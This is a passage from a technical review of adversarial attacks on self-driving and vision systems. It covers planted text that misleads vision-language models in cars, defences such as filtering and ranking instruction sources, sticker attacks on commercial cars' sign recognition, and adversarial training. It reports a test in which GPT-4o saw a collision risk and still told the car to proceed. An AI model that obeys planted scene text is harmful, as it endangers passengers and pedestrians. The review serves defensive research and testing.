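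Most of these rates are multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from only 26 photographs. Zero failures in 26 photographs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13%, which is too high for a device that tells a blind person where the stairs are.

Li and colleagues did not count a wrong direction as a successful attack if the model attributed it to the sign. Makers of smart glasses could similarly have the assistant say "a notice here claims the floor is flat", so that the wearer can decide whether to believe it, but a driverless car has nobody to make that decision.

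### Text that a vehicle has to obey

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore all text in view, but this would make a car dangerous even without an attacker. It would drive past "road closed" boards and ignore temporary speed limits or a police officer's board telling it to stop. Burbano and colleagues point to videos of autonomous vehicles struggling with flaggers, the workers who direct traffic around roadworks.

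A carmaker could instead accept text only on recognised types of sign. This would exclude posters, T-shirts and most of the signs in the CHAI experiments, but also a handwritten warning that a bridge has collapsed. It would not stop somebody from copying an official sign. The toy road sign in Atlanta may have affected the Waymos because it looked like an official one.

Other methods try to remove only suspicious text. Li and colleagues had a language model score each piece of text in a photograph and blurred the pieces that looked like hostile instructions. This cut Qwen3-VL-235B's three worst results from 100% to between 11% and 16%. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) replace text that seems likely to influence the answer with two different irrelevant texts and check whether the model's answers agree. They report recovering 67.9% to 75.0% of cases and harming 0.5% to 1.1%.

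But they measured this on collections of typographic attacks. For a car, text's influence on the answer is weak evidence of an attack, because a "road closed" board should influence what the car does. Even if the harm rate were the same on the road, a car that read 1,000 signs a day would give five to eleven extra wrong answers daily.

Separating reading from deciding is more promising. One program could read all the text but pass on only items from a fixed list, such as "temporary limit, 30" or "road closed". The planning software would receive only those items, so a poster could not give it any other order. An attacker could still forge an item on the list. Another drawback is that anything unusual would have to go under "other", and carmakers adopted vision-language models largely to handle unusual situations. The defence also does not fit a single network that turns camera images directly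 into steering.

Fixed rules can check the resulting action instead of the text. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, recommends against letting a language model directly control the parts that move a machine. A rule against driving towards pedestrians would block the worst outcome in the DriveLM test if another part of the system detected the pedestrian. It would not block a legal turn into a street where robbers are waiting, or stop a police drone from following the wrong car.

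Such rules also do not help when the attacker wants the machine to stand still, since stopping usually counts as safe. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) notes that false but plausible warnings can keep a robot stopped. An attacker may also use text to delay a decision, the subject of *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026). At 30 mph, a car travels more than 13 metres during each extra second of calculation.

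Developers can also train models to rank their sources of instruction, with the maker's rules first, the user's requests second, and text in the scene last. This suits an assistant that summarises documents, which should almost never follow instructions in the documents themselves. On a road, however, text in the scene sometimes has to take priority over the user, as when a police officer holds up a stop board and the passenger asks to keep going. The model would have to establish from the picture alone that the person with the board is a police officer. Ranking also doesn't protect against false statements, such as a sign that says a roof is safe to land on, because they aren't instructions.

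It is hard to predict from one model how such training will affect another. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that vulnerability to text in images varies so much between models that no single defence suits all of them. A carmaker therefore has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

The Santa Cruz team plans to study ways to authenticate text, such as by letting a machine verify who issued an instruction. Burbano and colleagues expect this to work where the maker can list everyone allowed to give instructions, as in a household with a smart speaker. But on a public street, the person waving a car away from a gas leak may be a passer-by with no credentials.

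A carmaker could respond by letting unverified text make the car more cautious but never less. The car would stop for the passer-by but would not drive on just because of a sign. Protesters could then stop it with a piece of cardboard, but they can already do that with a traffic cone. The rule fails at roadworks, where a flagger may need to send the car through a red light or into the oncoming lane. Human drivers obey because of the worker's clothing, the cones and the behaviour of other traffic, some of which an attacker can imitate more easily than others.

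Burbano and colleagues conclude that a machine has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission. The vision-language model, the obvious candidate for making that judgement, can get it wrong. In the corridor test, GPT-4o recognised the risk of a collision and told the car to proceed anyway.

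## Testing whether the whole vehicle is misled

Most experiments described so far measured whether a network gave a wrong answer, and only a few measured whether a vehicle then did something wrong. An attack has component-level success if the network errs, and system-level success if the vehicle acts wrongly as a result. For example, stickers that hide a stop sign in 70% of camera pictures have a high component-level success rate, but their system-level success rate is zero if the car detects the sign in the other 30% and stops.

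### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on cars on sale to the public. They borrowed or rented four of these five recent models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which model they left out or which result belongs to which car. All four cars show the driver the road signs their cameras detect. One recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits, and one recognises both, which makes five pairs of car and sign.

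The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between networks in physical tests, including the one that Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018. They had to rebuild all three because nobody had released the code. They designed each attack once against YOLO v5 and once against Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each type of sign and 30 combinations of pattern and car. They tested each combination by driving past the sign three times at 5 mph, in bright sunshine on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the display did not show a stop sign before the car passed it, or did not show a speed limit as the car passed.

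The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three runs for the other two. In both of those, it hid a stop sign from the same car, the one that recognises both types of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

The original figures were also a poor guide to which attack would work. Eykholt's method had transferred in only 18.9% of cases, but one version of it hid the stop sign from this car every time. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, never worked on it, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

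Three runs per combination are very few. If all three succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 29%, and if all three fail, it could be as high as 71%. Wang and colleagues argue that the camera has many chances to detect the sign on each approach, so a few more runs would probably not change the results. They also estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because the estimate counts every car the five brands sold, as if each brand used a single system.

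The test measured only what the display showed, not how the car moved. A driver watching the road would still see the stop sign, but a car that brakes for signs by itself might not stop.

### Signs that stay in memory

One reason for the many failures may be a design that the team calls "spatial memorization", in which the system stores a detected sign's type and position until the car has passed that position. To test for it, the team showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, in every trial. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

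With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work throughout the car's approach, but an appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose a camera takes 20 pictures, or frames, of a sign, the attack succeeds or fails independently in each frame, and a single detection is enough to store the sign. A hiding attack that has a 90% chance of working in each frame then has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of succeeding overall. An appearing attack that has only a 10% chance in each frame has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of succeeding overall.

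These results depend heavily on both assumptions. The table shows how they change if the system requires several detections in a row, or if detection succeeds or fails together in neighbouring frames. In every row, the network reports a sign in one frame out of ten on average, whether the sign is real or a phantom.

| Detections needed to store a sign | How frames are related | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
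|---|---|---|---|
| One | Independent | 12% | 88% |
| Two in a row | Independent | 84% | 16% |
| Four in a row | Independent | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| One | Same result within each block of five | 66% | 34% |
| Four in a row | Same result within each block of five | 66% | 34% |
| One | Same result in all 20 | 90% | 10% |

If frames are independent, requiring four detections in a row seems to eliminate almost all phantom signs. If errors come in blocks of five, the same rule lets a third of phantoms through and is no better than accepting a single detection. Errors on a road tend to come in blocks because neighbouring frames show the sign from nearly the same distance in nearly the same light. In the team's measurements, Eykholt's pattern hid a stop sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames from five to ten metres. A tester therefore needs to record the order of successes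 and failures as well as their average.

Wang and colleagues built the memory into a new measure of success. Let d be the distance over which the camera can detect the sign, v the car's speed, and t the time for which the system must see a sign before storing it. The approach then contains m = d / (v · t) chances to store the sign. The tester divides the distance into n stretches and measures the share of frames in which the attack works in each one, hᵢ for hiding and aᵢ for appearing. The overall success rates are

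hiding = Π hᵢ^(m/n), and appearing = 1 − Π (1 − aᵢ)^(m/n),

where Π means multiplying the results for all the stretches, and m/n is the number of chances in each stretch. With five chances and a 50% success rate in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97% of the time.

The team applied this measure to the three hiding attacks, this time with full knowledge of the networks. The most effective attack had hidden the sign in 87.1% of frames, but its corrected rate was 45.1%. The rates for the other two fell from 56.8% to 6.6% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. The correction can also change which attack appears more effective. One research group had published both a hiding and an appearing attack, and the hiding attack was about three times as effective when averaged over frames. After the correction, the appearing attack succeeded in 87.6% of cases, nearly twice as often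 as the hiding attack. Phantom signs may therefore be the more serious problem for a car with this kind of memory, but the tests on the four cars did not include any.

The corrected figures are still rough, because nobody outside the manufacturers knows t. The experiments showed only that one second is long enough, so the team averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second. At 30 mph, the formula gives Eykholt's attack a success rate of about 15% if t is one second but only 2% if t is half a second. The formula also treats the chances as independent, and the table above shows how much this assumption can change the result.

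Memory does not explain all the results from the car park roof either. The car that does not store signs resisted all six patterns, while two patterns worked on one that does. The networks in these cars may differ too much from the ones the attacks targeted.

### Whether the car can still brake in time

An attack can also fail because it hides the sign at the wrong moment. Some of the same researchers had shown this a year earlier in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to four, and measured how often each of four detectors missed the sign at each distance. Then they ran a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, and removed its stop-sign detections at those rates.

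The most successful attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average, but no attack made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack left the sign detectable in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was still following the sign when the car had to brake.

The 71.2% figure is misleading because the test's detector, YOLO v2, could not find even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, and the average counts every frame from beyond that distance as a success for the attack. An unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of about 66% by the same calculation. A component-level result means little without the result for an unaltered sign at the same distances.

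The team then redesigned the attacks for the whole car, with two changes. Earlier attackers had given every size of sign in the picture equal weight, but a car approaching at a steady speed sees a small, distant sign for much longer than a large, near one. A sign of width L at distance D appears

s = f · L / D

pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/s². A width of 50 pixels therefore occurs in four times as many frames as a width of 100, and the team weighted the sizes accordingly. They also concentrated on the distances between the point where the detector can first find the sign and the point where the car can no longer stop in time.

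Together, these changes raised the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line by about 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLO v5 at 35 mph, that share rose from zero to 100%, although the average share of frames in which the attack hid the sign rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%. A small change in how often the attack hides the sign can therefore greatly change how often the car crosses the line, if it occurs at the right distance from the sign.

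Whether the original attacks failed also depended on how hard the car braked. When the researchers limited the car to gentle braking at 35 mph, the original attack on YOLO v5 made it cross the line in up to half of the runs. Stopping from that speed takes about 36 metres with gentle braking and about 20 with hard braking. The attack hid the sign in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 metres, so a car that braked gently was more vulnerable because it had to detect the sign from farther away.

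Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs. A T-shirt pattern published by another group led the simulated car to hit the person wearing it in 47% of runs, and in 82% after Wang and colleagues improved the pattern. In the stop-sign simulations, the software removed detections at random within each stretch of road. Real misses come in longer streaks, which would make a tracker drop an object more often, so the simulations may have underestimated how effective hiding attacks are.

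### Software that overrules the network

Even when a network gives the wrong driving direction, other software may prevent the car from following it. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three complete driving programs, called agents, in the simulator CARLA. Other researchers had submitted these agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails) to a public competition. The team had white-box access to the networks but left the rest of each agent unchanged. They designed patches to make the car stop or steer out of its lane, and placed them on the road.

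The stopping attack worked on all three agents. The researchers optimised patches using each agent's own network, so this shows that the method works across the three agents, but not that a single printed patch would.

The steering attacks on TCP and NEAT all failed at first. The patches changed the direction the networks predicted, but both agents compare this direction with the next point on a GPS route and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. Even when the team replaced the network's prediction with a constant left turn, the car stayed in its lane. With TCP's GPS rules disabled, the patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT still turned correctly without the rules, probably because its controller, which converts the planned path into steering commands, absorbed the relatively weak error. A constant wrong direction did get through the controller, so the controller would not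 stop a stronger attack.

For TCP, the GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. They offer no comparable protection against stopping attacks, because a route shows the direction of travel but not whether the road is clear. A manufacturer could not just program the car to ignore unexpected stops, because some will be for real pedestrians. Earlier research found that GPS rules can also cause errors in ordinary driving.

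All three agents rely on cameras without LiDAR, and the team tested them at only two places in one town. The results show that software outside the network can block an attack, but a carmaker would have to test its own rules to find out which attacks they block.

### Where to run the test

Recorded drives are the cheapest to test with and can cover thousands of scenes, but the recording stays the same whatever the network outputs. *AD²* (2026) calls this open-loop testing and considers it insufficient. In a closed-loop test, the network's output controls the car's movement, which changes the next camera image. An open-loop test may count an error that the car would have corrected a moment later. It may also miss small errors that build up, like those that made OpenPilot drift out of its lane.

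Tests on recorded drives can also mislead if the attacks are weak. *Off the Rails* (2026) found that printable patches lowered one driving planner's score by at most 3.3% across a large set of recordings, while digital attacks lowered it substantially. The paper attributes the small drop to the difficulty of making one patch work everywhere, not to general robustness. A supplier who quoted only the patch result would make the planner seem safer than it is.

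In a simulator, the vehicle's actions change what it perceives next, and researchers can run repeated crashes without damaging real cars. However, simulated scenes don't look exactly like real ones. The stopping patch for TCP worked only after Wong and colleagues adjusted its design for the simulator's colours and lighting, and they also switched off the lighting effects on the patch. An attack may therefore fail in a simulator because of how the software draws it, or succeed because the software leaves out glare and shadow.

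A simulated car may fail even without an attack, so a tester has to run every scene with and without one. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop attacks on two driving models that reason in text before they act. Attempts to change the planned path succeeded in 72.0% of cases for one model and 48.0% for its successor. Some scenes were unsafe even without an attack, and in those the failure tended to happen sooner under attack.

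The tester must also decide what counts as harm. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies attacks that lead a car to a destination the attacker chooses while it appears to drive normally. A test that counted only collisions and lane departures would record such a trip as safe.

Small research vehicles add real cameras, motors and delays. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran ten trials of each attack on a small robot that followed a track. When they projected false lane lines onto the floor, the steering command differed from normal by 0.274 on average, compared with 0.018 without an attack. The projection was the only physical attack they tested, and the others assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software.

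One of these software attacks shows how a hardware test can mix the effect of altered pictures with the effect of a slower computer. The attack altered every third camera picture in many small steps, which the vehicle's own computer had to calculate. Processing time rose by 3,360%, the frame rate fell by 68.5%, and the steering command differed from normal by 0.419. A printed pattern would not slow the computer. Delaying or dropping frames without altering them changed the steering by less than 0.1, so the slowdown probably explains only a small part of the effect. Nguyen's team did not measure whether the vehicle left its track, and the vehicle moved at only one to two metres per second, which leaves far more time for correction than a car has on a road.

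A test on a full-size car is still unrealistic if the attack is artificial. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran path-predicting networks on an Audi Q8 at real junctions. The attack raised the error in the predicted end of the path from below ten centimetres to up to about eight metres. But it changed a list of 97 numbers inside the software, such as the car's speed and the positions of nearby vehicles, and not the camera pictures. The predictions were never sent to the steering or brakes. The experiment shows that these networks are sensitive to small errors in their input, but not that an object on the street could cause such errors or that the Audi would have left its lane.

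On a closed site, researchers can let the car respond to a real pattern, but they usually have to drive slowly for safety. The car park had a 5 mph limit. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. Suppose a pattern has a 90% chance of hiding the sign during each second, and the car stores the sign if it detects it for one second. The hiding attack would then succeed in about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and about two thirds at 30 mph. The slow test may therefore have made the commercial cars look safer than they would be on a road.

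Commercial cars are the only ones on this list that customers drive, but outsiders usually cannot inspect their internal systems. When an attack fails, the cause could be the network, the memory or a difference in the camera. A software update may also change the result without the tester knowing.

No single setting avoids all these errors, so a tester learns most by running the same attack in several. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes applying the same image changes to the network alone, to the driving hardware in the laboratory and to a car on a public road. Comparing the results can reveal where an error grows or disappears. Such testing is expensive even on the study's limited scale of one vehicle and one route.

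### How dangerous the published attacks are

These results give good reasons to think that published attacks are less dangerous than they appear. Reported success rates often include distances at which the car no longer needs the sign or could not have detected it. Many attacks assume white-box access, and a car's memory or steering rules can cancel the errors these attacks cause. When Wang and colleagues tested the most promising attacks on real cars, 28 of 30 combinations failed.

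But black-box tests on commercial cars probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The team used existing methods without adapting them to these cars, and an attacker could go further. The low average also understates the risk from someone who can buy or rent the same model and try several patterns in private, because that person needs only one that works. Two of the six stop-sign patterns worked every time on one car. The simulations from 2023 suggest that redesigning attacks can make them much more effective, since attacks that never made the car cross the stop line in the main tests did so in most runs after the redesign. The redesign required white-box access to the detector, which an outsider would have to replace with a similar network or a great many trials.

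High success rates per frame and failed black-box attacks are therefore both weak evidence about whether a car is in danger. The manufacturer can run a more informative test because it knows the network's weights, the tracker's rules and the braking distance. It can design a pattern to mislead the complete system, then drive the car towards it on a test track at normal speed. If a supplier reports only that published patterns failed, a buyer should ask whether anyone has tried to design one for that car.

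## Making the network itself harder to mislead

If a manufacturer finds in testing that a pattern can mislead its car, it could change the tracker, the braking rules or the network. Changing the network is the most direct repair, but the right change depends on why the network is vulnerable. If the cause is a shortage of training pictures, engineers can collect more. If the vulnerability is a side effect of how networks store information efficiently, removing it will make the network less accurate or more expensive, however many pictures they collect.

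### Why networks are vulnerable

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that attacks work because networks add up many small changes to their inputs. This explains why aligned changes succeed where random noise fails, but not why some networks resist attacks far better than others with the same number of inputs. That resistance depends on the weights a network learns in training. In 2020 RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers tested under attack, listed two networks of identical design. The one with ordinary training classified none of the attacked pictures correctly, while the one trained to resist attacks classified 62.76% correctly.

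Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2018 that a network needs more data to resist attacks than to classify ordinary pictures. The 2020 ranking supports this claim. Of two networks of another design, both published that October, the one trained with extra pictures scored 65.87% and the one trained without them scored 57.14%. More data helps, but developers have since used hundreds of millions of artificial pictures, and a large gap remains.

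Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered a different reason. They concluded from their experiment with mislabelled photographs that the faint changes contain patterns that are correlated with the classes. If so, networks will keep learning such patterns in ordinary training, because they improve accuracy. A network that doesn't use them will be harder to attack but will have less information to work with. Other researchers dispute this interpretation.

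In 2025 two research teams traced the weakness to how networks store information. Each layer of a network passes on a list of numbers, and the network represents each property it recognises, called a feature, as a particular combination of those numbers. There are usually more features than numbers. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, distinguishes 1,000 classes using a list of only 512 numbers, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Some features therefore have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i in a picture and oᵢⱼ is its overlap with feature j, the network's reading for feature j is

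aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · oᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers all the other features.

On ordinary pictures the sum stays small because few features are present at once. Suppose "stop sign" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features. If three of those are present at full strength, they add 0.3 to the stop-sign reading, and the network can avoid a mistake by ignoring readings below 0.4. But an attacker can raise all 50 features by a barely noticeable 0.2 each, which adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0, as much as a real stop sign would.

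To test this, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 numbers (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025). When they made each feature rarer in the training data, the networks packed in more features, which overlapped more, and generally became easier to mislead. Training the networks on attacked examples reduced the overlap. In a full-size image classifier, a many-step attack raised the estimated number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128. They could not change the overlap in a real network, so they cannot say how much of its weakness the overlap causes.

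Stevinson's team gave some small networks as many numbers as classes, so that no features had to overlap, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Their experiments also help to explain why attacks transfer between networks. Only 5% of attacks transferred between separately trained networks when the training data left the arrangement of features open, but 98% did when the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. If this holds for larger networks, keeping a network's weights secret gives a carmaker little protection against an attacker who can train another network on similar pictures of roads.

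The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues made an image classifier sort pictures into ten classes using a layer of only two numbers. The overlap between classes then closely predicted which other classes' scores an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16. The two-number version classified only 58.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-number version, so the clearest evidence comes from a network too inaccurate for a commercial product. The researchers conclude that overlap is enough to cause the weakness, but that there may be other causes.

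These explanations are compatible. Overlap may determine which small changes add up, and Gorton and Lewis suggest that the patterns Ilyas's team found are interfering combinations of useful features. They also point out that if overlap is the main cause, a robust network has to give up some of the capacity that overlap provides. The theory of predictive patterns implies that making a network robust reduces its accuracy, for a different reason. Only the shortage of data could be fixed without such a loss, and it does not seem to explain the whole problem. Engineers cannot yet remove the cause directly, so they mostly train the network on attacks.

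### Training on attacked pictures

Ordinary training adjusts the weights, w, to make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could produce within a limit. In the notation used earlier, the developers look for weights that

minimise E[ max L(w, x + d, y) ], where the maximum is over all d with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

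Here E is the average over the training pictures. For each picture, the computer first solves the inner problem by running a many-step gradient attack. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. As the weights change, old attacks stop working, so the computer has to generate new ones throughout training.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describes a typical way to train a network on altered pictures. The attack changes each pixel value in ten steps of 2 brightness levels, with the total change limited to 8 of the 255 levels. Training balances the loss on altered pictures against the loss on unaltered ones, because a network that resists attacks but misreads ordinary pictures would be useless.

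The simple stop-sign detector from earlier multiplied each of 10,000 values by +0.01 or −0.01 and added up the results. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε = 0.01 can change the total by at most ε · Σ|wᵢ|, which is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. Adversarial training favours weights with a smaller Σ|wᵢ|. A detector that used only the 100 most informative values, with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, would have a sum of 10, so the same attack could change its total by at most 0.1. But it would ignore the other 9,900 values, each of which may contain a little useful information, so it would probably make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

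RobustBench measures robust accuracy, the share of test pictures a network still classifies correctly under attack. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. Its two best-known tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table's 2022 record for ImageNet is the result that *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported as the new best. The latest figures are from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares RobustBench's hardened networks with ordinary ones.

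| Classifier | Test and limit per value | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top of RobustBench, late 2020 | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Top of RobustBench, July 2026 | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 93.6% | 75.28% |
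| Reported record, 2022 | ImageNet, 4 levels | 74.36% | 38.61% |
| Top of RobustBench, July 2026 | ImageNet, 4 levels | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Adversarial training has produced real progress, unlike several published defences in the 2020 ranking that scored below 2% under AutoAttack. But on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an attacker can still change the top network's answer for about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise classify correctly. The attacker does this by changing pixels by at most 3% of the brightness range on CIFAR-10 and less than 2% on ImageNet.

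The top two networks in the ranking date from 2024, and none listed is newer. Progress may have slowed, or fewer researchers may be submitting their networks, in which case a better one may exist elsewhere.

Bartoldson's team studied whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained 233 combinations of network and training set, with up to 100 million artificial pictures, and fitted formulas to the results. They used the formulas to predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would rise slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

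The researchers then examined the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, on which attacks had defeated their best network. Three members of the team tried to classify the altered pictures. Assuming they would have been right about the rest of the 10,000, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. They judged that 727 of the pictures no longer matched their original labels, and some clearly showed a different animal. Leaving out those 727 raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. Three people are a very small sample, and they were hardly independent because they were checking their own network's mistakes, but the result suggests that the test counts some reasonable answers as errors.

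The record has since risen by only about 1.6 percentage points, to 75.28%. Amini and colleagues achieved this by modifying a network of the same design after training. The small gain is consistent with the prediction of slow progress, but one improvement in the same year is too little evidence to confirm where the ceiling lies.

### What hardening costs

With ten attack steps per picture, each training step takes about nine times as much computing as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. A carmaker that retrains its network every month would need the extra computing each time.

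Training with a single attack step takes much less computation but can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 61.58% for one-step training against changes of up to 4 levels. With a limit of 8 levels, the network still classified 84.89% of unaltered pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy was zero. A supplier could truthfully say that such a network had undergone adversarial training and was 85% accurate. A buyer also needs to know which attack the supplier used for testing, because the paper's own training method scored 51.31% against a 50-step gradient attack but only 42.43% against AutoAttack.

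Hardening also makes networks less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 30 hardened ImageNet networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same design and found the hardened ones 8.52 percentage points less accurate on average. For CIFAR-10 the average loss was 7.59 points, although many of those comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the same one. Research papers usually report a hardened network's accuracy without the ordinary network's, so a buyer who reads only that 78.80% of unaltered pictures were classified correctly cannot tell how much hardening reduced accuracy.

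The earlier estimate of when hardening pays assumed that a hardened network errs no more often under attack than otherwise. The results above show that this is too generous. Let q be the hardened network's robust accuracy, z the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and r the cost of an error caused by an attacker relative to an ordinary error. If every attack on the ordinary network succeeds, hardening pays when

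r · p · q > (1 − p) · z.

The ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison have an average q of 46.69% and an average z of 8.52 points. If all errors are equally harmful, attacks would have to make up about 15% of inputs before hardening did more good than harm. If an error caused by an attacker is 10,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one, one attack in 55,000 inputs would be enough. With one attack per million inputs, an error caused by an attacker would have to be more than 180,000 times as harmful. The best current networks would do better than these averages, which include older networks. Still, a carmaker that hardens its network could easily cause more crashes through additional ordinary mistakes than it prevents by resisting attacks.

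Better methods may reduce this loss of accuracy. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compares ways of hardening vision-language models. Models hardened with earlier methods were 49% to 56% accurate on unaltered pictures, compared with 64% to 67% for the paper's own method. On pictures altered to mislead the model, one version of the new method was 48.4% accurate and an earlier method was 48.2% accurate, so at least part of the loss came from the hardening method used. Neither method would stop a model from obeying a sign that says "turn left", because the model reads such a sign correctly.

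### What the training leaves out

Adversarial training prepares a network only for the kinds of change that the inner attack can produce. A limit of 8 brightness levels allows a faint pattern over the whole picture, but a black sticker on a white part of a sign can change a value by all 255 levels. Training within that limit gives no reason to expect that the network will resist the sticker. Gilmer and colleagues misled the hardened digit network with a few drawn lines for the same reason.

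Developers can train a detector on adversarial patches, but attackers can then design new ones. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes repeated rounds of this with the detector YOLOv10. The researchers designed patches against the detector, trained it on them, designed new patches against the retrained detector, and repeated the process. Each round of training made the detector more resistant, but the next generation of patches still lowered its performance. After a product is released, attackers can design patches against its current detector, and the manufacturer can't respond until its next update.

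A broader training set can reduce the problem. *PBCAT* (2025) prepares detectors for physical attacks by training them on small patches combined with faint changes to the whole picture. A carmaker could also vary the distance, viewing angle and light. But each addition requires more computing and a realistic simulation, and the network must handle them all with the same weights. Testing needs to be just as broad, because a network that does well under one limit on the size of a change may fail under another. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing program, therefore attacks each network under several such limits.

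This training cannot prevent some attacks. When a microphone turns ultrasound into an audible command, the speech recogniser transcribes the words correctly, so the training has no error to remove. Similarly, a more robust image classifier would not correct a distance that separate stereo software had miscalculated.

### Proving a limit by adding noise

High robust accuracy means only that the attacks tried so far have failed, and a better attack might succeed. A certified bound removes this doubt for changes up to a stated size. Gorton and Lewis list two ways to obtain one. Verification calculates what outputs a network could give for a range of inputs. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in a 2019 paper, treats the network as a black box, so it is easier to apply to large networks.

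The device makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each one, runs the network on all of them and chooses the most common label. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, which measures its typical size on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and let p now be the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label. No change smaller than

R = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the device's answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution: Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre.

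The formula is based on the easiest way for an attacker to change the majority. The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the original picture, and 90% of them lie in the region that the network labels "stop sign". The worst case for the defender is a region with a flat edge, because moving the cloud straight towards that edge reduces this share as quickly as possible. The centre of the cloud is then 1.28 standard deviations from the edge, and the attacker has to move the centre to the edge before the share drops to half and another label can win.

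With s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes them all equally, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.64 / √150,528, or 0.0017 per value, which is less than half of one brightness level out of 255. The ImageNet test in RobustBench allows changes of size 6.1 by the same measure, almost ten times R, although those changes are also very faint.

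A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels covers less than 1% of the picture and contains 1,200 values. If it changes each value by half the brightness range, the size of the change is 0.5 × √1,200, or about 17, which is 27 times the bound. To cover this sticker with p = 0.9, the noise would need a standard deviation of 13.5, more than 13 times the full range from black to white, and no network could recognise anything in such a picture.

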